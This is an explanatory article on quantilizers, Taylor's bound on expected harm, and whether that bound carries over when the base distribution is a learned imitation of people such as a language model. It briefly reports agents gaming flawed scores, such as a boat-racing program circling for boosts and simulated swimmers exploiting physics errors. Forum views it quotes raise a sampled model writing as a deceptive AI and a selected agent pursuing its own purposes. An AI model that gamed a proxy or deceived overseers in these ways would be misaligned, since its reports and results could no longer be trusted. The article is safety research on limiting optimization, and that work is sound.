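# Quantilizer safety bounds when the base distribution is a learned imitation of humans

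## The quantilizer guarantee and what it assumes

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an artificial agent meant to outperform ordinary human behaviour while staying close to it. The agent starts from a distribution of actions that its designers already trust, keeps only the best-scoring fraction, and picks one of those at random. Jessica Taylor developed the idea while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, an index page of forum writing on the subject, lists her first post under 28 September 2015. Her paper "Quantilizers: A safer alternative to maximizers for limited optimization" followed at an AAAI workshop in 2016.

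The design is appealing because of a simple theorem, which limits the agent's expected harm to a known multiple of the harm that the trusted distribution would cause by itself, even if the score overlooks that harm. In practice, nobody has the trusted distribution. The obvious substitute is a machine learning model trained to imitate people, but the theorem then limits the agent's expected harm to a multiple of the *model's* harm, which may differ considerably from the people's. How much safety the theorem still provides is disputed, mostly because of rare but very harmful actions.

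### Maximizing a flawed score

Designers rarely manage to write down everything they want from an agent, so they rank its actions with a proxy utility, a score that may leave out things people care about. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market and whose score doesn't account for market crashes. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists cases from actual software. A program playing a boat-racing game circled repeatedly to hit the same boost and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that evolved for walking speed grew large legs and fell over. Simulated swimmers drew free energy from errors in the physics code.

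These cases are old and harmless, but current systems share their structure. Developers now steer language models with a reward model, a second model trained on people's preferences to score outputs. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) treats such a reward as an imperfect proxy for what users want, because the preference data are noisy and training is partly random.

A stronger search makes the problem worse. Suppose a score is exact for nearly every action a person might take but far too high for one in a billion. Its average error on ordinary behaviour is tiny, so a designer who tested it there would be satisfied. But a maximizer searches for the highest-scoring action, however odd, and that may well be one with an inflated score. This is a version of Goodhart's law, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019)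 distinguishes four forms of the law (regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial), which tend to appear in roughly that order as optimization gets more powerful. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* presents quantilization as an answer to the extremal form, in which aggressive optimization of a proxy takes the agent out of the region where the proxy is accurate. In this account, the base distribution marks out that region.

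### The definition

A quantilizer needs a set of possible actions, a base distribution that gives each action *a* a probability p(a), a proxy utility, and a quantile q between 0 and 1. It sorts the actions by proxy utility and works down from the top until it has covered a share q of the base distribution's probability. Each action above this cut-off gets probability p(a)/q, so these actions keep their relative frequencies from the base distribution. Actions below the cut-off get zero probability. Often one action straddles the cut-off, and it gets the remaining probability.

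If four actions have base probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, in ascending order of proxy utility, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps only the top 10% of the base probability. The top action supplies 5 percentage points of that, so its new probability is 0.05/0.1 = 50%. The next action supplies the other 5 points and also gets 50%, while the two most common actions get probability zero. A smaller q means stronger selection. At q = 1 the quantilizer is the same as the base, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer limited to actions the base sometimes takes.

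MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, which means settling for any outcome above some threshold. The standard objection to satisficing is that building a maximizer and handing control to it is a very effective way to clear a threshold. A quantilizer is less exposed to this objection because it delegates to a maximizer only if the base distribution sometimes does, and it will seldom do so if that action is very unlikely under the base distribution. This defense therefore depends on the choice of base distribution.

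### The guarantee in two steps

The first step shows that no action becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was under the base. Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action *a*. By definition, it equals p(a)/q above the cut-off and zero below it. The base probabilities of the straddling action and all the actions above it add up to at least q, so their shares p(a)/q add up to at least 1. The actions above the cut-off take their full shares, which leaves the straddling action with at most its own share, so the 1/q limit holds for it too.

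For the second step, let c(a) be the cost of action *a*: the harm that the proxy utility misses, never negative, and unknown to the agent. Then

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) · Σ p(a)·c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right side is the base's expected cost divided by q. The inequality holds term by term because every c(a) is zero or more. If some action had a negative cost (a hidden benefit), replacing Q(a) with the larger p(a)/q could lower the sum, and the step would fail.

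A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% has at most ten times the base distribution's expected cost, and one that samples from the top 1% has at most a hundred times. The proof doesn't depend on knowing what the cost is or which actions carry it. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even for someone who can't confirm that any particular apple is good.

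To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that people doing a certain job cause a disaster of cost 1,000,000 with probability one in a billion per decision, and cause no other hidden harm. Their expected cost is 1,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 0.001. An agent that quantilizes their behaviour at q = 0.01 then has an expected cost of at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1.

The expected cost reaches 0.1 only if every disastrous action scores in the top 1%. The quantilizer then keeps all of them, and the chance of disaster rises from one in a billion to one in ten million. If the score is unrelated to disaster, the expected cost stays at 0.001. If every disastrous action scores below the top 1%, it falls to zero. A maximizer choosing from the same human actions by the same score could do far worse. If a disastrous action had the highest score, the maximizer would take it every time, at a cost of 1,000,000.

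### Why no other rule does better

Taylor showed that a cap on probabilities is the best tool available to a designer who knows only that the base distribution's expected cost is small.

Suppose the designer wants a rule whose expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's for every non-negative cost function. Such a rule can't take any action a with probability greater than p(a)/q, because it would exceed the bound if that action carried all the cost. Obeying this cap on every action is also sufficient to meet the bound. The quantilizer maximizes expected proxy utility under the cap by giving the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

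Carey restates the result in terms of the competing strategies. If the hidden harm falls on the action that a strategy favours most relative to the base, that strategy does no better than the guarantee of a quantilizer with the same maximum ratio. A strategy that ever takes an action the base never takes has no guarantee, because that action could be arbitrarily harmful while the base's expected cost remained zero.

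A popular family of methods adds a score for performance to a score for resemblance to the demonstrations and chooses the single action with the highest total. When actions vary continuously, each single action has probability zero under the base distribution, so an agent that settles on one can lose without limit, even if the action looks quite human. The quantilizer's randomness is therefore essential to the guarantee, because an agent that always takes the same action may have settled on one with hidden harm.

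The theorem leaves the choice of q to the designer. Let k be the base's expected cost, in the same units as the proxy utility. The guaranteed total is then the average proxy utility of the kept actions minus k/q. In the example, going from q = 0.01 to q = 0.001 raises the worst-case cost from 0.1 to 1, so the stronger selection is worth it only if it adds more than 0.9 in proxy utility. If all actions score about the same, selection gains nothing and plain imitation (q = 1) is best. If, for every q, the guaranteed total is below what inaction would give, a cautious designer leaves the agent switched off.

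### Hidden benefits and butterfly effects

The guarantee assumes that cost is never negative, that the base distribution's expected cost is small, and that the agent can sample from the base distribution itself. Carey's analysis suggests that the guarantee depends heavily on the first assumption, even though it sounds like a technicality.

Carey sets up what he calls a robust reward problem. True performance is the proxy utility plus a missing reward, which may be positive or negative and which the agent cannot see. The agent also has a distribution of human demonstrations, and it knows only that the missing reward averages at least −k over them. The reasoning is that a good teacher may forget to mention something but will still do it properly when showing the task. He then asks which strategy has the best guaranteed performance across every missing reward that meets this condition. The answer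 depends on what the proxy can leave out.

| What the proxy may leave out | Best guaranteed performance | Strategy that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Harms of any size, no benefits | Average proxy utility of the kept actions, minus k/q | Quantilizer |
| Benefits of any size, harms up to a limit L | The larger of (a) the highest proxy utility minus L and (b) the demonstrations' average proxy utility minus k | Maximizer for (a), pure imitator for (b) |
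| Harms and benefits of any size | The demonstrations' average proxy utility minus k | Pure imitator only |

The bottom row is the most damaging for quantilizers. Any strategy that differs from the demonstrations must take some action more often than the demonstrators did and another less often. If the first action carries a huge hidden loss and the second a balancing hidden gain, the demonstrators' average does not change, but the other strategy can perform arbitrarily badly. Only exact imitation avoids this problem. For example, if the demonstrators take two actions worth −X and +X equally often, they break even, but an agent that takes the bad one 51% of the time loses 0.02X on average, and X has no limit.

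The guarantee weakens sharply if human actions can have even modest hidden benefits. Carey extends Taylor's theorem to a missing reward that can rise as high as some limit B, which raises the worst-case loss by B(1−q)/q. With B = 1 in the running example, the worst-case loss at q = 0.01 rises from 0.1 to 99.1. For example, 99% of people's actions might each bring an unnoticed benefit of 1, while the other 1% each bring an unnoticed loss of 99.1. The average is still −0.001, but if the harmful actions are also the top-scoring 1%, the quantilizer chooses only from them and its expected loss is 99.1.

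A designer can satisfy the first assumption by defining cost so that it is never negative. Taylor counts as cost only the amount by which an action turns out worse than doing nothing, so an action that turns out better has cost zero. The proof then holds, but the second assumption becomes harder to meet. In the case just described, the people's expected cost under this definition is about 0.99, roughly a thousand times the 0.001 of the running example, because their benefits no longer offset their harms.

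Taylor worried that real life might look like this. Small choices have long chains of consequences, the so-called butterfly effects, and it could be that most ordinary actions turn out either very good or very bad. People cannot tell which, so the good and the bad roughly cancel in what they do. The expected cost of ordinary behaviour would still be high, with an equally high expected benefit beside it. A quantilizer might keep most of the cost and lose the benefit. MIRI's summary accordingly lists, among the weaknesses Taylor found, scenarios where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. (The other weakness on that list is repeated games, where an agent selects again and again.)

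How seriously to take this depends partly on the task. If the proxy is unrelated to the distant consequences, selecting on it leaves the mix of good and bad consequences about the same, and the quantilizer does no worse than people do. The guarantee is still useless in that case, because it covers the worst pairing of score and harm, and a bound of a hundred times an already large number rules out very little. Counting harms but not benefits seems most reasonable for a limited task in which people have put everything important into either the score or the demonstrations, a result only somewhat better than a person's would be enough, and the agent has little scope to crowd out large benefits that nobody had noticed. It is a poor fit for an agent with broad freedom to act in the world.

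### Why the base would be an imitation

The remaining assumption is that the agent can sample from the base. According to MIRI, Taylor suggests using a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. This is the human distribution, h, the distribution of actions that real people would take in the situation at hand. It is a sensible choice because people have been taking actions drawn from h for a long time, and their record gives some reason to think its expected cost is low.

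However, nobody can write h down. Carey notes that in practice a quantilizer has recorded examples from the base distribution, not the distribution itself, and his own experiments with simple games had this limitation. A fixed set of recordings does not cover situations that nobody has recorded. People also cannot supply fresh samples on demand. A quantilizer at q = 0.01 uses about one draw in a hundred, so a person would have to propose a hundred independent plans for every decision and would save little time by having the agent. A trained model addresses both problems because it generalizes from the records and produces new samples quickly. Such a model is a learned imitation, written m.

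Taylor et al. (2016) judge that specifying a fully aligned goal by hand appears impossibly difficult, and consider the alternative of doing what a trusted human would have done, given some time to think. They caution that imitating an engineer who designs a new jet engine might require a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be much harder to learn than designing engines. They knew of no work that had established which imitation tasks come with a statistical guarantee.

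Learned distributions that could serve as a quantilizer's base are now plentiful. A large language model, for example, is a probability distribution over sequences of text given what came before, and its developers first fit it to text that people wrote. GreaterWrong still describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design, but a commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, a forum post, gives a recipe for building one. The builder trains a policy that seems safe, such as a language model or a human imitator, then draws samples from it and scores them to estimate where the top fraction begins. The builder then keeps drawing until a sample reaches that threshold.

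The same commenter offers a simpler substitute that is "almost as good", which is to draw n outputs and take the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling). An action can be chosen only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. So best-of-n raises no action's probability by more than a factor of n, and its expected cost is at most n times the base's, just as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. However, a quantilizer at q = 0.01 always picks from the top 1%, whereas the best of 100 draws falls outside the top 1% about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power 100).

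When the base distribution is an imitation of a person, it is unclear where its variety should come from. A very good model may predict the person's next action almost with certainty, leaving hardly anything to select from. With a less accurate model, the spread in predictions may reflect quirks of the learning algorithm more than anything about the person. One proposed solution is to vary the starting conditions, such as the order of options in a list or a stray thought the person has just had, and collect what the person would do in each case. This seems workable in many situations but silly in some, such as making the room slightly warmer when the person is deciding whether to wear a jacket.

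Imitating humans can also limit a quantilizer's usefulness. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, an Alignment Forum post that considers an estimate of human actions as the base distribution, describes a system that can solve Sudoku but not in the way a person does. Its imitation of a person filling in the grid will usually fail to solve the puzzle. A quantilizer built on that imitation will usually fail too, unless q is very small, which makes the bound loose.

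### Ways to compare two distributions

A learned base involves two distributions, the human distribution h and the learned imitation m, and the theorem applies to whichever one the agent samples from. In the running example, the expected cost under h is 0.001. If the agent samples from m, the bound is m's expected cost divided by 0.01, and m's expected cost has to be established separately. Most arguments about it use one of a few measures of how far apart two distributions are, and these measures behave very differently where actions are rare.

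The simplest way to compare two distributions is the density ratio, which is how many times more probable an action is under one than under the other. If one weather forecaster gives rain a 50% chance and another gives it 10%, the density ratio for rain, first to second, is 5. The quantilizer's cap limits this ratio, so no action is more than 1/q times as probable under the quantilizer as under the base distribution.

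Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For the forecasters it is 0.4, the gap between 50% and 10%. Because it measures differences rather than ratios, a change in an event's probability from one in a billion to one in a million has almost no effect on it.

KL divergence is the average log density ratio, and its value depends on which distribution the average is taken over. Averaging over the first forecaster's probabilities gives 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51, while averaging over the second's gives about 0.37. If the second forecaster ruled out rain altogether, the first figure would be infinite and the second would be only 0.69. KL(P‖Q) denotes the average over P, and it is large when P often produces outcomes that Q makes very improbable.

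For a quantilizer at q = 0.01, the divergence KL(quantilizer‖base) is at most ln 100, about 4.6, because the ratio of an action's probability under the quantilizer to its probability under the base never exceeds 100. A small KL divergence, however, does not rule out a very large ratio on a rare action. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* analyzes an agent that maximizes its score minus a penalty for leaving the base. If the penalty is proportional to the largest log density ratio, the best strategy is a quantilizer. If it is proportional to the KL divergence, the best strategy multiplies each action's base probability by an exponential function of its score and then rescales, so a high enough score can raise a rare action's probability by a very large factor.

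The direction of the KL divergence also matters when the base is trained. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies agents that must keep KL(agent‖base) small, where the base is a Bayesian imitation, a predictor that weighs many hypotheses about a trusted policy by how well they fit the evidence. The paper notes that such a predictor can be relied on only to make KL(trusted policy‖imitation) small. This divergence is an average over what the trusted people do, so it gives almost no weight to actions they almost never take.

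## The case that the guarantee carries over to an imitation

The quantilizer theorem holds for any base distribution the agent can sample from, whether or not it describes people. An agent that quantilizes a learned imitation m therefore has an expected cost of at most m's expected cost divided by q. A language model that is harmless on average is enough, provided q is not too small, and the designer doesn't have to show that the model matches people.

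MIRI already states the bound relative to whatever distribution the agent samples from, and mentions actions weighted by human likelihood only as an example. In one of its illustrations, an AI system is meant to cure cancer, but its flawed score favours a plan that lowers cancer rates by making another terminal illness more common. A quantilizer is unlikely to adopt this plan if its base distribution gives the plan a very low probability, and a model can do that without reproducing anyone's exact probabilities.

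### Which errors matter

Many of an imitation's errors have no effect on the bound. The model's expected cost, as a multiple of the people's, is

Σ m(a)·c(a) / Σ h(a)·c(a).

If people sometimes take each costly action that the model might take, the ratio of the model's expected cost to people's expected cost is an average of the density ratio m(a)/h(a), with each action weighted by its share of people's expected cost. Harmless actions have no weight, so differences confined to them, such as duller prose or a different but equally good route across town, don't raise the expected cost.

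In the running example, people cause a disaster of cost 1,000,000 once in a billion decisions. A model that causes it twice as often has an expected cost of 0.002, which raises the bound at q = 0.01 from 0.1 to 0.2. A model that causes it half as often lowers the bound to 0.05, which is better than a perfect imitation would achieve. Imitation errors become a problem when the model takes costly actions a thousand or a million times as often as people do, or takes harmful actions that people never take. The opposing view is that learned models make such errors.

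Defenders can also point out that nobody has measured the human tail. The one-in-a-billion figure is invented, and a designer who sampled from real people would also have to assume some such figure. Even ordinary human variety is hard to measure. Ilia and Aziz (2024) note in *Predict the Next Word* that checking whether a language model varies as people do is difficult for whole passages, because it takes human judges or a reliable automatic substitute. It is easier for single words, where the model's samples can be compared with a recorded set of human continuations.

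This puts the two distributions on a more equal footing, though a newly trained model still lacks the long record that people have.

### Forum writers who lean this way

Most of the explicit support is conditional and comes from forum comments. One commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* argues that anyone who trusts a predictive model to predict the safe distribution correctly can build a quantilizer in practice. The commenter's example is a language model trained only to predict text, without reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning would move the model away from what people write and towards whatever earns reward. Someone in the same discussion predicts that such a quantilizer would be easy to build now but would perform too poorly to be worth using.

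Another participant worried that a very capable system could generate thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous plan, so that a random pick would probably land on one of them. The answer was that the system only chooses among samples from a learned approximation of what trusted humans do. Splitting a plan into a thousand variants divides its base probability among them, so the total stays the same.

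One commenter on Byrnes's *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* thinks quantilization is safe when the result is a slightly "lucky" human imitation, meaning behaviour that a person could well have produced on a good day. The commenter expects stronger selection to produce an unaligned intelligence that picks human-like behaviours because they serve its own purposes, and suspects that this point may come early if the agent selects at every step. The other person in the exchange had been willing to call such a quantilizer "aligned" but did not personally accept the quantilization picture.

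*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post by Jermyn, applies the scheme to a language model. The builder trains the model on human text, then prompts it with a task and a statement that the writer is a good person who wants to accomplish it. A single sample is about as safe and as capable as a random good person, so it is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry. Adding "extremely capable" to the prompt makes the work better but also riskier. For example, the model might write as a biologist whose invention happens to make engineered pandemics more likely. Taking the best of many samples increases both capability and risk further. The model may produce the output of a biologist better than any now alive, or of a deceptive AI pretending to be one.

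Jermyn concludes that the approach probably succeeds at being nearly as safe as a human, but is little more powerful than one. It also takes a lot of computation. At q = 0.01, about a hundred samples yield under seven bits of selection, and the money might be better spent on a bigger model. MIRI's summary mentions a possible solution called "targeted-impact" quantilization, in which the agent has low impact in some restricted domain but not necessarily overall. Jermyn could not follow the argument for it and thought it led to the same algorithm.

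A commenter under the post rejects the comparison, arguing that quantilizers were never supposed to make generative models safer. The commenter compares them instead with non-generative models, over which they have an advantage only if the training data are safe and light filtering is enough for the task. This seems right as a reading of the theorem, which only limits how much worse the quantilizer can be than its base. The commenter expects the statistical trade-off between safety and filtering to matter little, and worries more that the training distribution isn't safe to begin with. So even this defence needs a separate argument for its main premise, that m is harmless.

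### Prompts also select

A prompt can narrow the base distribution before the quantilizer selects from it. Ryan Carey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, treats language models such as GPT-3 as quantilizers because they generate human-like text, but calls any resulting guarantee very weak. He takes q to be the probability that a human would write the prompt, which is tiny. The reasoning is the same as in the theorem. If a prompt has probability w, conditioning on it multiplies the probability of each text that begins with it by 1/w. If w is one in a trillion, the bound is a trillion times the expected cost of human text in general.

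A defender can reply that the right base is what people write *after* such a prompt. On this view, no selection happens before sampling, and q refers only to the later filtering. The reply holds if those continuations are safe. However, the model has seen few human continuations of unusual prompts, so the designer has less reason to trust m for them.

Conditioning could also replace filtering, which discards most samples. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* argues that optimizing the world for a given utility function yields a very weird world, whereas a generative model might yield a normal-looking one that also scores high. A commenter under Jermyn's post describes a model trained on records that include rewards, such as records of people playing the video game Breakout. The builder conditions it on a reward in the top 5% of those seen before and gets a quantilizer at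 q = 0.05 without discarding samples. Filtering samples from m respects the cap of 20 relative to m by construction, but a conditioned model respects it only if it has learned what top-5% behaviour looks like, including its rare parts.

### Costs that a learner could detect

A commenter on Taylor's 2015 post made a more ambitious proposal. The commenter saw no tractable way to find an agent that does well against every possible cost function, and no obvious way to train one, since the trainer has no access to the objective. The commenter therefore suggested requiring the bound only for cost functions that are efficient to compute and that a learner could discover. The trainer could then train the agent in parallel with a cost model that searches for a cost function on which the agent does badly compared with the base distribution.

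A reply replaced the cost model with a bettor, an idea from the first commenter's writing on mimicry. One system takes an action, and a second system bets, at some odds, that the action came from the AI rather than the base distribution.

The right odds turn this game into the quantilizer's cap. Suppose each action is equally likely to come from the agent or the base. The bettor may pass or bet, and a bet wins 1 if the agent produced the action and loses 1/q if the base did. Betting on action *a* then earns, on average,

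½ · (Q(a) − p(a)/q).

No bet is profitable exactly when Q(a) is at most p(a)/q for every action, which is the cap that makes the theorem work.

A real bettor can't recognize every action, so let f(a), between 0 and 1, be the amount it stakes on action *a*. If no staking rule the bettor could learn makes a profit, then for every such rule f, the agent's average of f is at most 1/q times the base's average. Let c be a cost function whose largest value is C. If c(a)/C is one of those staking rules, the quantilizer bound holds for c, even if the trainer doesn't know what c is.

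The base's side of the game can also consist of recordings of real people. The bound then refers to h directly, so the designer doesn't have to argue that an intermediate model is harmless. This is probably the best version of the case for a learned system.

### What a small margin costs

Training will not push the bettor's advantage to exactly zero. Suppose first that the designer trains an imitation m and then quantilizes it, and that no test in the class (each scoring actions from 0 to 1) has averages under m and h that differ by more than a margin δ. For any cost in the class, the expected costs under m and h then differ by at most δ·C. The quantilizer's expected cost is at most

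(people's expected cost + δ·C) / q.

In the running example, C is 1,000,000, so a margin δ of one in a million makes δ·C equal to 1, which is a thousand times the people's expected cost of 0.001. At q = 0.01, this raises the bound from 0.1 to 100.1. To add no more than 0.001 to the expected cost of m, the margin would have to be one in a billion, the same as the frequency of the disaster, and verifying a margin that small is itself a sampling problem.

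The betting game gives a tighter bound if the bettor plays against the finished agent. The bettor's leftover advantage is then added after the division by q, so selection no longer multiplies this error. The bound becomes the people's expected cost divided by q, plus δ·C. With the same margin, this is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so the error term alone is still ten times the original bound of 0.1.

These figures are worst cases, and simple systems can come close to them. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (2022) constructs one in the proof of its first theorem. The demonstrator stays forever in one safe state, and every other state has the maximum cost. The imitator takes a different action from the demonstrator with a small probability δ. The total variation distance between their behaviour is at most 4δ. The imitator spends about 3δ of its time in the costly states, so if δ is one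 in a million and the maximum cost is 1,000,000, its average cost is about 3, compared with zero for the demonstrator.

A commenter on Jermyn's post said that the guarantee disappears if the hidden cost of an action has no upper limit, and the reply was sceptical that useful limits exist. The commenter is right when the designer uses a margin to carry the guarantee over from people to an imitation, because the largest possible cost then appears in the formula. Taylor's theorem itself requires only a finite expected cost under the base distribution, which allows very large harms if they are rare enough.

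Costs outside the class have no bound. A bettor that can't recognize a subtle structural flaw in a bridge design can't bet on it, however often the agent produces one. Training the agent to raise its score may also favour high-scoring designs whose flaws the bettor overlooks. The proposal is therefore most convincing when the bettor is at least as good at judging actions as the agent is at finding them.

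*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) compares human demonstrators with several learners on a hidden cost. One learner, SAC-GAIL, is an existing adversarial method that trains an imitator against a second network, which tries to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the demonstrations. The humans had a cost of 0.00 and the imitator 44.80. Four times as many demonstrations did not lower the imitator's cost, which was then 46.39. The imitator also earned less reward than the humans (7.17 against 11.39 on the smallest dataset), so it was a poor imitation overall, and a better bettor could presumably have distinguished it from the humans. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the argument about small margins, but it does show that adversarial training doesn't guarantee a small margin.

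Training a quantilizer may be harder than building one by sampling. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, a co-author of a proposal for risk-averse AIs says that how to train one is an open problem. This doesn't necessarily contradict the forum writers who find building one easy, since they mean drawing samples and discarding most of them. The exchange under Taylor's post was about agents that would have to search for good actions directly because drawing 1/q samples would be too slow.

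### From a KL penalty to a quantilizer

Taylor's post on Rényi divergence offers another way to train such an agent on a learned base. Rényi divergence is a family of measures of how far one distribution is from another, with a setting α that determines how much the largest density ratios count. For an agent's distribution P and a base m, it is

D_α(P‖m) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E[(P(a)/m(a))^(α−1)],

where E is the average over actions drawn from P. As α approaches 1 this becomes the KL divergence, and as α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio. The exponential reweighting and the quantilizer described earlier are therefore the two ends of one family, and penalties with α in between give intermediate strategies.

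The choice of α matters a great deal for rare disasters. The table applies three settings of α to the running example, assuming the base causes the disaster once in a billion decisions. Each row gives the worst outcome possible when the agent's divergence is at most ln 100, the maximum for a quantilizer at q = 0.01.

| Setting | What it limits | Highest chance of disaster | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
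| α = 1 (KL divergence) | Average log density ratio | About 1 in 4 | About 250,000 |
| α = 2 | Average density ratio | About 1 in 3,200 | About 315 |
| α = infinity (quantilizer) | Largest density ratio | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |

Taylor's training method estimates the divergence from samples. For the infinite setting, the trainer draws n actions from the agent, averages their scores, and subtracts a penalty for the largest ratio among them. This requires computing the probability of each action under both distributions, which is possible with language models. But the trainer sees only the sampled actions, so it can miss rare ones. If the agent causes the disaster once in 100,000 decisions, that is 10,000 times the base rate and 100 times the cap, with an expected harm of 10. A sample of 1,000 actions would include the disaster only about 1% of the time, and otherwise the estimate would look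 fine.

### When the model can't do it the human way

Taylor's Sudoku case raises a different difficulty, which would remain even if the imitation were entirely harmless. Suppose the AI can solve the puzzle only in its own way, and gets a correct grid once in a million attempts when it imitates a person. A quantilizer then needs a q of about one in a million to solve the puzzle reliably, so its guarantee is a million times the imitation's expected cost. If that cost were 0.001, as in the running example, the bound would be 1,000. A finite α lets the agent solve the puzzle more easily, but Taylor notes that there is then little assurance that the agent will solve it as a human would.

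She suggests that something like "meeting halfway" might be necessary. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the human operator deliberately does the task in a way that is easy to imitate. The method builds on adversarial training, which Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* describes as a contest between an imitator that answers questions and a distinguisher that guesses whether a human wrote the answer. The operator adapts to what the machine can do, and nobody needs a formal test of whether the task is done. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* adds that researchers will probably do this anyway, by demonstrating the kinds of tasks that available systems can manage, and says it is useful to make the process explicit so people can think about it in advance.

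One forum commenter doubted that imitation needed this repair. The commenter thought that a good sequence predictor will learn every human ability it is able to learn, and that complaining that it should simply solve the task amounts to wishing for safe general AI.

Meeting halfway, where operators change how they work to suit the machine, could make the guarantee more useful, because an imitation that often succeeds allows a larger q. But it also changes the human distribution. The evidence that people's actions are rarely disastrous comes from people working in their usual way, and it may not apply to operators using an unfamiliar method.

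## The case that imitation errors void the guarantee

A designer who samples from a model but wants a guarantee in terms of people's expected cost has to relate the model's expected cost to theirs. Two inequalities do this, but both can fail when the model takes a rare and very costly action that people don't, which is the error critics worry about most.

### From the model's cost to people's

One inequality uses the density ratio. Let R be the largest value of m(a)/h(a) among the actions that carry any cost. Then m(a) is at most R·h(a) for each of them, so

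Σ m(a)·c(a) ≤ R · Σ h(a)·c(a),

and a quantilizer built on m has an expected cost of at most R/q times people's. If the model takes no costly action more than three times as often as people do, the designer pays a factor of three for using it. The size of the costs doesn't matter. However, a single costly action that people never take makes R infinite, and the inequality then rules out nothing.

The other inequality uses the total variation distance, D. The model's expected cost can exceed people's only because m makes some actions more probable than h does. The extra probability on those actions adds up to D, and none of them costs more than the largest cost C, so

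Σ m(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ h(a)·c(a) + C·D.

Dividing the right side by q gives a bound for the quantilizer. This is the earlier margin bound with the class of tests widened to include all possible tests. It covers actions that people never take, but it too guarantees nothing if harm has no upper limit.

Proofs about imitation learning often rely on similar conditions. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023) includes a result that an expert's expected cost carries over to a policy trained to reproduce the expert's trajectories, provided the cost is bounded and changes only gradually as the trajectory changes. Many ordinary costs, such as distance from a target, do change gradually, but the costs of disasters often don't. A vehicle that stops a centimetre short of a cliff edge follows almost the same path as one that goes a centimetre too far.

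A small KL divergence doesn't solve the problem either. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell point out that two policies can both be close to an imitation while one is infinitely far from the other. Suppose the imitation matches people except that 1% of the time it takes an action they never take, and the agent matches the imitation exactly. Then KL(people‖imitation), which training can make small, is only about 0.01, but KL(agent‖people) is infinite because the agent sometimes takes an action that has zero probability under the human policy.

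Cohen and colleagues also show that total variation distance is a poor constraint on an agent. An agent that maximizes its score while staying within a fixed total variation distance of its base increases the probability only of actions that are optimal by that score. This holds even if the base is a perfect copy of the trusted people.

### An imitation that is 99.99% human

Suppose that m is a very good imitation. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000 it draws from the human distribution, and in the remaining case it does something else, so its error mass ε is 0.0001. Someone who read 1,000 of its outputs would see no error at all about 90% of the time. Suppose also that 1% of the errors are catastrophic, with the same cost of 1,000,000 as in the running example, and that the rest are harmless. (These figures are invented, like the earlier ones.)

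Catastrophic errors then occur with probability 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million, and add 1 to the expected cost. People's own disasters add just under 0.001. The model's expected cost is about 1, roughly a thousand times people's, so the bound at q = 0.01 rises from 0.1 to about 100.

A designer who knew only the error mass could not have worked this out. The total variation inequality covers the case where every error is a catastrophe, so its bound is about 10,000, a hundred times too high. The density ratio gives the right figure if the model's catastrophic errors are the same disasters that people cause, in the same proportions but about a thousand times as often. If even one of them is a disaster that people never cause, the ratio is infinite.

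The bound depends heavily on how many of the errors are catastrophic. If only one error in 100,000 were catastrophic, the errors would add 0.001 to the expected cost, and the bound would be 0.2 instead of 100. Someone who thinks imitation errors are nearly all dull prose and odd word choices can therefore accept the calculation and still trust the model. Assessing the risk requires an estimate of how many errors are harmful, as well as the size of ε.

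### How selection concentrates errors

How close the quantilizer comes to the bound depends on where the proxy ranks the errors. The errors have a total probability of ε, so they can fill at most a share ε/q of the slice that the quantilizer keeps, which happens if the proxy ranks them all above everything people do. With ε = 0.0001 and q = 0.01, this share is 1%, a hundred times the errors' share of the base distribution. Once q is no larger than ε, errors can fill the whole slice, and the agent may never sample human behaviour.

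The table shows the worst case for the imitation just described, where the proxy ranks the catastrophic errors highest and the other errors just below them.

| Quantile q | Cost bound with people as the base | Share of errors in the slice | Chance of disaster | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | About 100 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 100% | 1 in 100 | About 10,000 |
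| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 100% | Nearly certain | About 1,000,000 |

Designers need the small quantiles in the lower rows for tasks where the base distribution rarely succeeds. Taylor's Sudoku solver, for example, needed a q of about one in a million, a hundredth of the error mass here.

Imitation errors would do much less harm under other rankings. Garbled text, for example, would probably score badly, so the quantilizer would discard it. A critic therefore has to explain why harmful errors would score well.

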